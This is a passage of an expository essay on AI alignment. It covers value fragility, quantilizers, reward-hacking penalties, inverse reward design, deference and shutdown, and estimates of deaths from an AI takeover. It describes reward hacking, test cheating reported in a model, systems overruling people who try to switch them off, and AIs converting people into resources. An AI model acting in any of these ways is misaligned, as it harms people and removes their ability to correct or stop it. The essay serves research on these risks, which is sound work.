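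Yudkowsky argues, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that greater intelligence would not correct the problem. A system can learn that a belief about the world is false when its predictions fail, but it gets no similar correction for a wrong goal if it behaved well in the cases its developers tested. Soares adds that the first capable minds will probably have many conflicting impulses, so what they end up wanting will depend on the details of how they resolve these conflicts.

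The sweetener example shows that selection for one result can produce a drive towards something else, and that the difference may appear only when new options do. It is weak evidence of how large the difference will be in AI. Developers can examine a model, test it in unusual situations and train it again, whereas evolution could not inspect a brain or explain what it was selecting for. Also, although people's tastes no longer always serve their biological function, people who drink diet cola still eat ordinary meals, perhaps because they want many things and get tired of each. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that humans have had only a few generations of advanced technology in which to pursue their tastes, and that a superintelligent system would go much further.

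### Whether other people's values are close enough

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why other humans' values should be safe if extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values ruins the future. The argument from extremal Goodhart sets no minimum for how different two sets of values must be for this to happen, so it seems to apply to two people as well as to a person and a machine.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content for the universe to repeat the best experience forever, or for people to live in experience machines. Yudkowsky used both futures as examples of lost value. Two people who both wanted to fill the galaxy with the best possible pleasure might disagree slightly about which kind was best, and each might therefore regard the other's perfect world as a waste. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so they can want different outcomes even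 without a philosophical disagreement.

Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines. Several lines run through the same stations in the middle of a city, so a passenger making a short trip can take any of them. At the edge of the city, the lines separate and end in opposite places. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but a universe designed entirely according to either view would horrify people who hold the other.

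Soares's description of early AI minds as a tangle of impulses also fits human minds fairly well. If reflection can lead such an AI system to almost any values, we need a reason to think it would not do the same to people. The usual answer is that humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, so they would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended properly. Without it, the argument implies that the only safe ruler is oneself. The same doubt then applies to one's future self, since reading a book or falling in love can slightly shift a person's values.

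Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and expects that a great many humans with such power would create something much better than a universe of paperclips. He thinks the problem should make people re-examine the assumptions behind it, including that a single agent will end up optimising the whole universe. In everyday life, differences in values rarely have such consequences. Nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care at least a little about what others want.

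People's everyday care for what others want could justify treating humans and AI systems differently. A person who wants others to have some of what those others value will leave room for it, even if they disagree about what the best universe contains. But if so, having this concern matters more than having similar values overall, and the argument that human values are a narrow target can no longer treat every small difference as fatal. An AI system with the same concern would also be safer than its other differences from humans suggest. Anyone who trusts other humans with the future but distrusts every imperfect AI system has to explain what the humans have that the system lacks.

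### Futures run by well-meaning people

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, ask how likely people are to reach a future close to the best one available. They worry that, even without a hostile AI system, a rich, peaceful and free civilisation could miss most of the value it could have achieved because it was wrong about something important. It might misjudge, for example, which digital minds can suffer, what makes a life go well, or what to do with the resources of space.

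A simple calculation shows how a few mistakes can have this effect. Suppose the value of a future, as a share of the best possible, is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of factors | Average value | Chance of achieving more than half the best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
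| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% |

Multiplying the factors is a strong assumption, because it means that one very low score makes the total value very low, as the loss of consciousness does in Yudkowsky's example. If value were the average of the factors instead, the chance of achieving more than half of the best possible value would stay at 50% however many factors there were. The result also depends on how the scores are distributed. A careful civilisation that scored 0.95 on each of five factors would still achieve 77% of the best possible value under multiplication.

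MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is easier to accept than Yudkowsky's because it sets a much higher standard for success. If the best possible future were a thousand times as good as a flourishing, improved Earth, that Earth would capture only 0.1% of the attainable value, even though its inhabitants might have wonderful lives. The size of the gap depends on how value grows with resources. If a galaxy of happy people is a billion times as good as a planet of them, leaving the galaxies empty loses nearly all the attainable value, but if extra happy lives add less and less value, a modest civilisation might already be close to the best possible.

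A small target can also be easy to hit for someone who aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The chance of a near-best future therefore depends less on how rare such futures are than on whether people will try to find out what is good and act on it. The paper also considers whether, if only a minority did this, they could get much of what they wanted by trading with everyone else, and whether threats could undermine those trades.

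The history of flight is some reason to think that people can hit a narrow target by aiming for it, but engineers knew at once when an aircraft failed to fly, and could build another. A civilisation that had settled on the wrong view of digital minds might not notice its mistake, and if it had used powerful AI to make its choices permanent, it could not try again.

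## Ways to limit how hard a goal is pursued

Developers who cannot get a goal exactly right can limit how hard a system pursues it. One way, called satisficing, is to let the system stop at a result that is good enough, such as a two-hour wait in an emergency department instead of the shortest wait possible. But a system can still reach a modest target by drastic means. It might even build a second system that maximises the same goal, since that would be a very effective way to reach the target.

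### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact limit in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* needs a goal, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as a person's. The quantilizer ranks the actions by their expected score on the goal and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

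Scaling the share q back up to 100% multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is 10 times when q is 10% and 100 times when q is 1%. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so the guarantee covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

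In the earlier example, one option in 1,000 gets the highest score but is worth −1. A quantilizer that draws from the same options gets these results:

| q | Chance of choosing a bad option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.93 |
| 6% | 1.7% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1.00 |

True value is highest when q is about 6%. At 0.1%, only bad options remain, so the quantilizer does as badly as a maximiser. The guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to be useful because it allows harm up to 1,000 times the ordinary level, and harm reaches exactly that limit.

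Best-of-10 sampling has the same limit, since it never makes an answer more than 10 times as likely. However, it sometimes returns a mediocre answer, and its average true value in this example is 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that quantilizing makes the best use of such a limit.

Quantilizers work well when bad options are rare and good ones are common. Suppose a proxy for setting 20 two-way railway switches ranks the worst setting, which causes a crash, first and ranks all the others correctly, like the catastrophic proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A maximiser always causes the crash, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of settings causes it about once in 10,500 decisions.

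*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent, which finds all the states where its observed reward is above a threshold and moves to one of them at random. The agent loses little reward on average if only a small fraction of states give false readings. Choosing at random helps because false readings tend to occur in the states that a reward-seeking agent prefers. If false readings were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would make no difference.

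### What counts as ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Developers could build one from recordings of people doing the task, or use a language model that imitates human writing. Either source can change over time. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. Handing a task to a maximiser was bizarre in 2015, but people now routinely delegate work to AI agents trained to get high scores.

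Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which errors in a goal quantilization protects against. He divides true value into the written goal and an unwritten part, and assumes the unwritten part averages no worse than −k when people demonstrate the task. If the written goal can miss harms but not benefits, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to the unwritten part, and no strategy has a better guarantee.

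The guarantee disappears if the written goal can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. For example, half of people's actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. Ordinary behaviour would then be harmless on average, but the top-scoring half might contain only the harmful actions. Without a limit on either, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

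Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty goals. One task rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving forward. The third rewarded a pinball player for points, which the player could collect endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

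In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more true value than systems that maximised the faulty goal. A quantilizer with q at 1% also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The results therefore give little reason to prefer quantilizers to copying people. The pinball result was surprising because pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain it, since the top 10% of 380 recorded games is only 38 games.

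Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a maintenance worker has a one-in-ten chance each day of skipping a safety check, which saves time. A quantilizer that tries to save time, and chooses afresh each morning with q at 10%, skips the check every day. If each skipped check does separate harm, the expected total is ten times the worker's, as the guarantee allows. But if the machine fails only after ten skipped checks in a row, the quantilizer is certain to cause a failure within ten days, compared with a one-in-ten-billion chance for the worker. Choosing a whole ten-day plan from the top 10% of plans would restore the tenfold limit, but it would make the system much less effective because the system would select once instead of ten times.

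### Staying near a trusted system

The KL penalty that developers use when training language models is a looser limit of the same kind. It limits the average change in the probabilities of actions, whereas a quantilizer limits the change for every action. The average can stay small despite a rare but extreme exploit, which is why the penalty fails against heavy-tailed error.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, proposes a different penalty. It starts from a trusted policy, such as the way careful people already drive, and considers proxies that are positively correlated with true reward in the situations this policy encounters. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the trusted policy did. Under this definition, a system that exploits a few flaws in its proxy but still improves on the trusted policy is not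 reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a system for reaching unfamiliar states rather than for choosing unfamiliar actions, because a small change in actions can lead to a very different state. For example, a car that copies a trusted driver except for one turn of the wheel on a bridge can end up in the river.

Their main theorem shows how much protection this gives. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and measure both in standard deviations under the trusted policy. To compare the two policies, divide how often the new one reaches each state and acts in a given way there by how often the trusted one does. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1, taken over the trusted policy's behaviour. Then

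true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If χ² rises to 4, the square root is 1.2 and the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

χ² divergence squares the ratio, so it is far more sensitive than KL divergence to rare, extreme behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that gives an answer with an enormous reward 1% of the time, the KL divergence was only about 0.15 nats, while the χ² divergence would be about 100,000.

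Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in training a chatbot. The penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions. A chatbot that writes a single answer has no later states to reach, so any advantage in that test must come from using χ² instead of KL.

The method needs a trusted policy that is already acceptable, and the proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. Nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy reaches each state in a complicated world, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a second network that learns to tell the new policy from the trusted one. A capable system might learn to exploit that network's mistakes too.

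### Stopping early

Stopping training early is simpler than adding a penalty, and Gao and colleagues found it just as effective in their experiments with reward models. Maier and colleagues describe early stopping as a deliberate optimisation error, because the developer accepts a model that is worse at its stated objective.

Developers who use human judges to decide when to stop optimising will struggle to detect small falls in quality. Suppose judges prefer the new model to the original 70% of the time at its peak and 68% a little later. Reliably telling these figures apart takes about 8,400 judgements at each point. Developers who save 20 versions and keep the one the judges liked best are also selecting for the judges' errors.

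If true value falls as smoothly as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping slightly late does little harm. On their best-of-n curve, going 10% past the peak (measured by the square root of KL divergence) loses 1% of the gain, and going 50% past it loses 25%.

The one-in-1,000 example is harder to handle because the harm comes from rare disasters, which may not show up in samples until it is too late. A developer who expects such harm has to set a limit beforehand, based on a guess about how common bad options are. The guess can be rough, since any q between 2% and 30% in the example gives an average true value of at least 0.84.

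### Uncertainty about the goal

A system could also hold back because it is unsure what people want. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the written goal as evidence about the true goal rather than as its definition. The system assumes that the designer chose a goal that would work well in the situations they had in mind. Among many possible true goals, it gives more probability to those that the written goal would have served well in those situations.

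In their example, a designer writes a goal for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later comes to lava. The goal would have worked equally well on grass and dirt whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the robot can't infer from it whether lava is safe. A robot that plans cautiously will go round the lava. Similarly, if the designer of the town's budget system forgot water because the supply had never changed, this method would make the system less likely to drain the supply.

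Stuart Russell, who worked on inverse reward design, has proposed that all advanced machines should be uncertain in this way. Their only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the machine first consults someone who knows which case applies and will stop a harmful action, the average rises to 9.

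This reason to defer weakens as the machine learns. When it is 99% sure that the action is good, consulting someone is worth 9.9 and acting immediately is worth 9.4. If the delay from consulting reduces that value by 1, the machine stops consulting once it is more than 98% sure. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*, because a machine that has learned all it can from people no longer gains anything by letting them correct it. People also make mistakes, which gives a confident machine another reason to overrule them.

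Confidence does little harm if the machine is right about what people want. But if their true goal is not among those it considers, more evidence will make it increasingly sure of whichever wrong goal best fits their behaviour. Suppose the town's system considers many goals, but each is a weighting of health care and housing. Every one favours draining the water supply, so the system expects no benefit from asking first. If a resident tries to switch it off, it can only conclude that the resident is making a mistake. Designers can widen the range of goals, but they could easily omit the same value they would have left out of a written goal.

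### Refusing certain kinds of action

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong long-term goal would probably create a world of little worth. He concludes that developers should try to build a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist shutdown, rather than one they would trust to optimise the world without correction. He thinks the instruction-following approach allows for much larger errors in the system's motives.

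These refusals apply to actions rather than outcomes. A system designed to minimise the number of lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. A system that refuses to lie rejects any action that is itself a lie, even if this will lead it to tell five lies later.

Carlsmith compares refusing an action with recognising a cat. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, yet they identify cats in most photographs. To refuse an action, a system only has to judge whether the action passes a threshold, which is more like classifying ordinary photographs than searching for the image that scores highest as a cat. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty. It might still refuse every lie that matters, just as two honest people can agree about everyday cases and disagree about bizarre ones.

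Even a system that looked for the action that best fit a slightly wrong idea of honesty would probably do something odd rather than try to take control. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, but choosing an action for its own qualities usually gives a system no reason to seek power.

But many useful systems will also have to pursue outcomes, such as making money over ten years. A system that searches hard for ways to achieve an outcome will look for gaps in its rules, so one that refuses to lie may find a way to take control without lying. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. It undermines the comparison with ordinary classification, because the system is searching for actions that its own rules misclassify.

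The danger depends on how many harmful routes are available. If the rules have a 99% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others, they have a 95% chance of blocking all of five routes but only about a one in 23,000 chance of blocking all of 1,000.

Carlsmith's answer relies partly on restricting the ways an AI system could take over. He is mainly concerned with systems of intermediate ability, which would not have thousands of easy ways to do so, and developers can reduce these systems' options further through security and monitoring. He also thinks people can identify many of the most important forms of misconduct in advance. Instructions could express the general idea of accepting correction as well as listing forbidden acts, and other AI systems could help find gaps in those instructions.

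He adds that a system may pursue an outcome only because it is following an instruction. If its understanding of instructions breaks down in an unusual situation, its pursuit of the outcome may break down too. The system would then become less useful, which is much easier to deal with than an attempt to take control.

The refusals also need the right strength. If they are too weak, the system will set them aside when it has enough to gain. If they are too strong, it will turn down useful work to avoid a tiny risk of breaking a rule, which is why Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake.

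His argument is most convincing for systems with few dangerous options. He says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives. He is somewhat reassured by how well the models of 2025 followed instructions in situations unlike their training. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol the following year is less reassuring, although cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing power. But he is right that the arguments for value fragility concern long-term goals, and that nobody has given a similar argument that a small error in a refusal would lead to disaster.

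### The cost of holding back

A quantilizer limits the chance of rare successes as well as rare disasters. If one ordinary attempt in a million would find a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. With a smaller q, it would find the cure more often but could also do more harm. A system that refuses certain actions is also less effective at some tasks. Carlsmith accepts that an agent that will not break the law has a harder time making money when it could have broken the law without getting caught.

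Competition can therefore favour systems with weaker limits. Suppose two companies sell trading systems, one that draws from the top 10% of ordinary trades and one that draws from the top 0.1%. The second company will probably report better returns until something goes wrong. Taylor's example of a badly specified goal is making money on the stock market without regard to whether this causes a crash. A crash would also hurt people who never bought the system.

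Maier and colleagues argue that training puts a similar pressure on a single system. Human control rules out some of the actions that would score highest, so optimisation favours ways around it. If only one company adopted the limit on optimisation they call for, it could lose customers to competitors.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful systems will tend to maximise one consistent goal, because any other way of choosing exposes them to guaranteed losses. For example, someone with inconsistent preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Carlsmith replies that a system can refuse to lie without having inconsistent preferences at any given moment. He also thinks the size of the losses matters. Among people, charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to success than perfectly consistent preferences do.

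Customers may also want some restraint. A business that uses an AI agent to make money does not want the agent to commit crimes on its behalf, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial demand for systems that try to optimise the whole future. But customers have less reason to pay for restraint when the harm falls on other people or appears years later.

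## Whether a well-aligned AI would treat people as resources

An AI system may need to be restrained from treating people as resources even if developers manage to give it a kind goal, such as filling the world with as much happiness as possible. The system would still need energy, raw materials and room to work, and people take up some of each.

### Why people are in the way

A goal is open-ended if a system can always score a little higher by using more resources. Making paperclips is the standard example, and proving as many theorems as possible is another. A human body runs on about 100 watts and contains matter that a factory could use, and the farmland that feeds it could hold solar panels. A system with an open-ended goal therefore scores higher by taking these things, even if it dislikes no one, unless something in the goal counts against taking them. In *But why would the AI kill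 us?*, Soares restricts the argument to an AI that is truly indifferent to people, in response to the hope that such an AI would have no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them.

An AI that cares about happiness is not indifferent to people, but it could still treat them as resources, as Carlsmith (2024) points out in *Being nicer than Clippy*. (Clippy is a nickname for the imaginary paperclip maximiser.) Total utilitarians judge a world by the sum of all the pleasure in it, minus the suffering, and a human body is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Suppose a computer could run an equally happy mind on a tenth of a watt. The 100 watts that keep one person alive would then support 1,000 such minds, and a system that killed the person to run them would add 999 happy lives to the total. A system that turned everyone into *hedonium*, the philosophers' term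 for matter arranged to produce the greatest possible pleasure, would be measuring pleasure correctly and pursuing a goal that some philosophers endorse.

Carlsmith describes a utilitarian reply that people should follow rules against killing even when breaking one seems likely to do good, because people who make such exceptions usually misjudge. This is a sound reason for a person to follow them. But it depends on human ignorance and bias, so it weakens as the decision-maker gets better at predicting results.

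A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed defining utility as whatever the members of a society want. Nearly all of them want to stay alive and do as they like at home, so a system that maximised utility would let them. This works as long as the membership is fixed. But if the system can create new members, it can use one person's share of energy to make 1,000 minds with easily satisfied wishes, which will together outweigh the person's. The designer could tell the system to count only those who already exist, but that is a separate rule about whom the system may replace, and it does not follow from a concern for welfare.

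### Theft, murder and odd hobbies

Carlsmith answers that human values include niceness as well as a favourite use for matter. By niceness he means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He cites an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, whom he could easily outthink and whose society does things he would find appalling. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape.

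People also recognise that some things are for others to decide. One of Carlsmith's characters, Jim, spends his evenings drinking in front of bad television, although he would get more pleasure from Mozart. A strict utilitarian objects to this, but most of Jim's neighbours think it is none of their business, even if they agree that he would enjoy Mozart more. Carlsmith uses the term *meddling preferences* for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs.

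To show how much this matters, he imagines a liberal society in which one group loves paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they spend their own money filling their garages and gardens with boxes of paperclips. Their values differ greatly from everyone else's, but it is hard to say what problem this causes anybody.

Now suppose these people are also unusually clever and hard-working. They make everyone richer through honest trade and gradually come to own most of the economy. Everyone knows they will never break the law or hurt anyone. They turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips, while the rest of humanity keeps large, secure homes in which to pursue love, music and whatever else it values.

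Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. It is like one country reaching empty land before another, whereas murder and theft are like an invasion. People may use force against an invader that they may not use against a competitor. A society that treats every difference in values as grounds for force will either be in constant conflict or eliminate those differences.

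The phrase "wrong values" can refer to two different faults: wanting something worthless, and being willing to kill people to get what one wants. The paperclip lovers want something worthless but leave everyone alone, while the hedonium maker kills people to make something that many of them value. A developer who judged the two only by what they would do with an empty galaxy would prefer the hedonium maker, despite its willingness to kill.

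Leaving people alone is not enough for a good future. Carlsmith accepts that a world could still respect property and obey its laws after love, joy and even consciousness had disappeared. Somebody with enough influence also has to care about these things.

Wei Dai, another commenter, worried about giving spare resources away too early. If humanity's descendants worked out after long study what the universe ought to contain, they might find that they had already given most of it to AI systems with other aims. Carlsmith replied that a small team of programmers could use the same reasoning to keep power from everyone else, promising to share it later if that turned out to be right. Wei Dai answered that the cases differ because other people would distrust the programmers and fight them, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions by themselves.

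### People as ends

For Carlsmith, the fact that someone does not want to die is a reason against killing them, though other reasons could in principle outweigh it. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy is stricter. It requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means, because they can choose for themselves and act on moral reasons. Using someone's body as raw material is about the clearest possible violation of this requirement, no matter how good the product is.

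Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023) applies this view to Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people prefer and help them get it. In her example, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. A machine that models people as satisfying preferences over their whole lives may conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objects to manipulation, the machine will hold back, but only as an adult humours a child who won't take her medicine. It may help her overcome her fear, but only as a way to get the treatment done.

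A Kantian machine would start by accepting that the patient has refused the treatment. It would then offer to help with her fear and leave the decision to her. The two machines might say much the same things to her, but only the preference machine would deceive her if it calculated that the good this did outweighed her objection to being deceived.

Russell's defenders can answer that a strong enough preference for making one's own decisions would produce the same behaviour. That is probably true for most patients, but the protection would then depend on how strongly each person holds that preference. Someone who had grown used to obeying others would have very little protection.

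Wright thinks that programmers can make a machine do the right thing, but that it cannot freely choose to do so because it is right. She therefore does not expect it to respect people for Kant's reasons. Her version of respect is a constraint on behaviour, much like the refusals to lie or seize power that Carlsmith recommends elsewhere. Her version also needs an extra argument to protect infants and people with advanced dementia, because Kant bases respect on the capacity for moral choice.

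### Cruelty in private

If an AI system must not interfere in what belongs to other people, it might have to stand by while someone tortures a child at home. Carlsmith replies that liberal societies have never understood privacy this way. They usually justify entering a home, or even another country, by the need to stop someone inside from violating someone else, and the same concern about violation protects a household from its neighbours.

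Carlsmith notices that Yudkowsky relies on this distinction to win an audience's approval for intervention. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, humans use force against aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The audience would not have approved of force against aliens who merely spent their wealth on something dull. Carlsmith thinks a visitor to a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers should mostly leave it alone, however much the visitor prefers fun to paperclips.

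A commenter called tailcalled objected that non-interference is too simple a standard. Parents who abuse a child override the child's will, but so do parents who decide what the child eats, send the child to school or agree to a vaccination. The difference is harm, and people disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. The objection is correct that non-interference is not enough by itself, since a system that respected people's choices would still need some idea of what is good for them. But a system can rule out killing a family and using their house for materials without first settling arguments about schooling.

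Computers may make the hard cases more common. If people can one day run conscious minds on their own machines, they could torture those minds without anyone else noticing. Carlsmith expects this to create new conflicts between respecting people's privacy and protecting these minds, and he does not claim to have resolved them.

### Whether only evolved creatures are nice

Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is specific to humans, or at most to evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default. Soares gives the reasons in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Kind people had more surviving children than unkind ones, probably because others trusted them and made alliances with them. But a creature can win trust in other ways, such as through a long record of honesty or a mind that others can read. An AI system under similar pressure might take one of those routes.

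Empathy may also depend on how human brains happen to work. If people model others with the same mental processes they use for themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI system may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may model people in a completely different format. Soares offers this as an example of how similar training could produce different results in a different kind of mind.

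Soares's last point is that a system may change its values when it reflects on them. A system that starts out somewhat kind may notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it. The doubt can eventually lead the person to stop, even though the pleasure is much stronger, so the current strength of a motive is a poor guide to whether it will last.

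A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* adds an explanation from evolutionary game theory. Genes spread locally, so our ancestors mostly met others who behaved as they did, and they met the same ones repeatedly. Those conditions favour cooperation. A powerful AI has little reason to expect that people will mirror its choices.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responds to much of this in an exchange under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He notes that Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human history that made people kind. He argues that if ten separate things can each push a mind towards kindness, kindness is not such a strange outcome, and other minds will have their own causes of kindness. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating users well. Christiano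 thinks these influences look at least as favourable to kindness as the ones that acted on our ancestors.

Neither side has much evidence, since humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species that anyone has studied. Soares shows that training does not automatically produce kindness, which is a much weaker claim than that kindness is almost impossible to produce, particularly if developers are trying to.

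### The price of sunlight

The dispute matters most if a very small amount of kindness would be enough, and at first sight it would be. Earth is a disc 6,370 km in radius as seen from the Sun, whose light spreads over a sphere with a radius of 150 million km. Earth's share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

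A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Some people conclude that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. A small sacrifice is easier to make, but an agent still needs a reason to make it.

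Trade would not necessarily stop an AI from treating people as resources. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky points out that this does not make trade more profitable than taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

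Sparing Earth would also mean giving up more than its small fraction of the Sun's output suggests. The planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 22 million watts for each person. If a happy artificial mind needs a tenth of a watt, a system that maximises total happiness would have to value one person above 220 million such minds before it let that sunlight through to Earth. The Sun's total output would matter only to a system that values extra resources less the more it has, or one that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people.

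Keeping people alive takes far fewer resources than preserving the rest of the planet as well. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more. A system with a weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore put them in shelters and use the rest of the planet.

### How far a little kindness would go

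Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to spare them, but he thinks a complete lack of concern is unlikely. People care a little about weak creatures that can do nothing for them, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on what such creatures want. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI system would spend less than a trillionth, and he sees no basis for such confidence. He still thinks that AI seizing power would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

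Soares grants that a trillionth could well give people an enjoyable future if it were spent in exactly the right way, but he doubts that an AI system would spend it that way. A system that wanted to satisfy the preferences of weak creatures might grant careless wishes that ruin the people who make them. It would also have to decide what satisfying a baby's preferences means, including whether the baby should grow up. Even humans might not choose to satisfy weaker creatures' preferences. Soares would rather spend $5 on helping fish to develop and learn about friendship than on satisfying every fish's existing preferences.

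Christiano answers that people who try to help someone usually try something else if the other person hates it. They also ask first and respect the other person's wish to run their own life. Another participant adds that anyone who is afraid of ruining an alien species can leave it alone. Christiano has the better argument here, because it takes very little philosophy to find out that someone doesn't want to die, even if working out what would be best for them may take a lot.

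His argument requires the concern to be for particular individuals who already exist, and much human kindness is not like that. One participant hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their own money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. Another expects that, after long reflection, they would not favour existing minds over better ones that could exist. An AI system that was kind in this way might feel real goodwill towards people and still replace them. A third participant replies that a kind system would foresee this and steer its reflection away from it, but it might not do so if each step seemed reasonable at the time.

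An AI that inherits a little human kindness may also inherit a little of the human desire for power over others. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want. He disputes only the claim that it would be completely indifferent to them and so use them for their atoms.

Ryan Greenblatt offers numerical estimates on this question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls speculative and low-effort. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. Keeping people alive would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He estimates about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including the possibility that somebody else, such as an alien civilisation,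 would reward them for it.

Greenblatt sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The systems might be so impatient that they would not accept even a month's delay. Several might be racing one another, so any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or they might never act on the motive, as people and organisations often fail to do easy things that they care about only slightly. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works.

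He also counts the people who would die in the takeover itself, and a small chance that the systems would actively want to kill people. He estimates that about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader who shared much of his reasoning put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70% to about 10%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the probability that the systems would care at all, which nobody knows how to measure.

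Greenblatt assumes that the systems he discusses are badly aligned, and a well-aligned system should have much more than a slight concern for people. But the danger also depends on what the system cares about. A system that cared enormously about happiness, but not about who has it, could still be more dangerous than one with a slight wish to let existing people live as they choose.

### Agents that targeted outsiders

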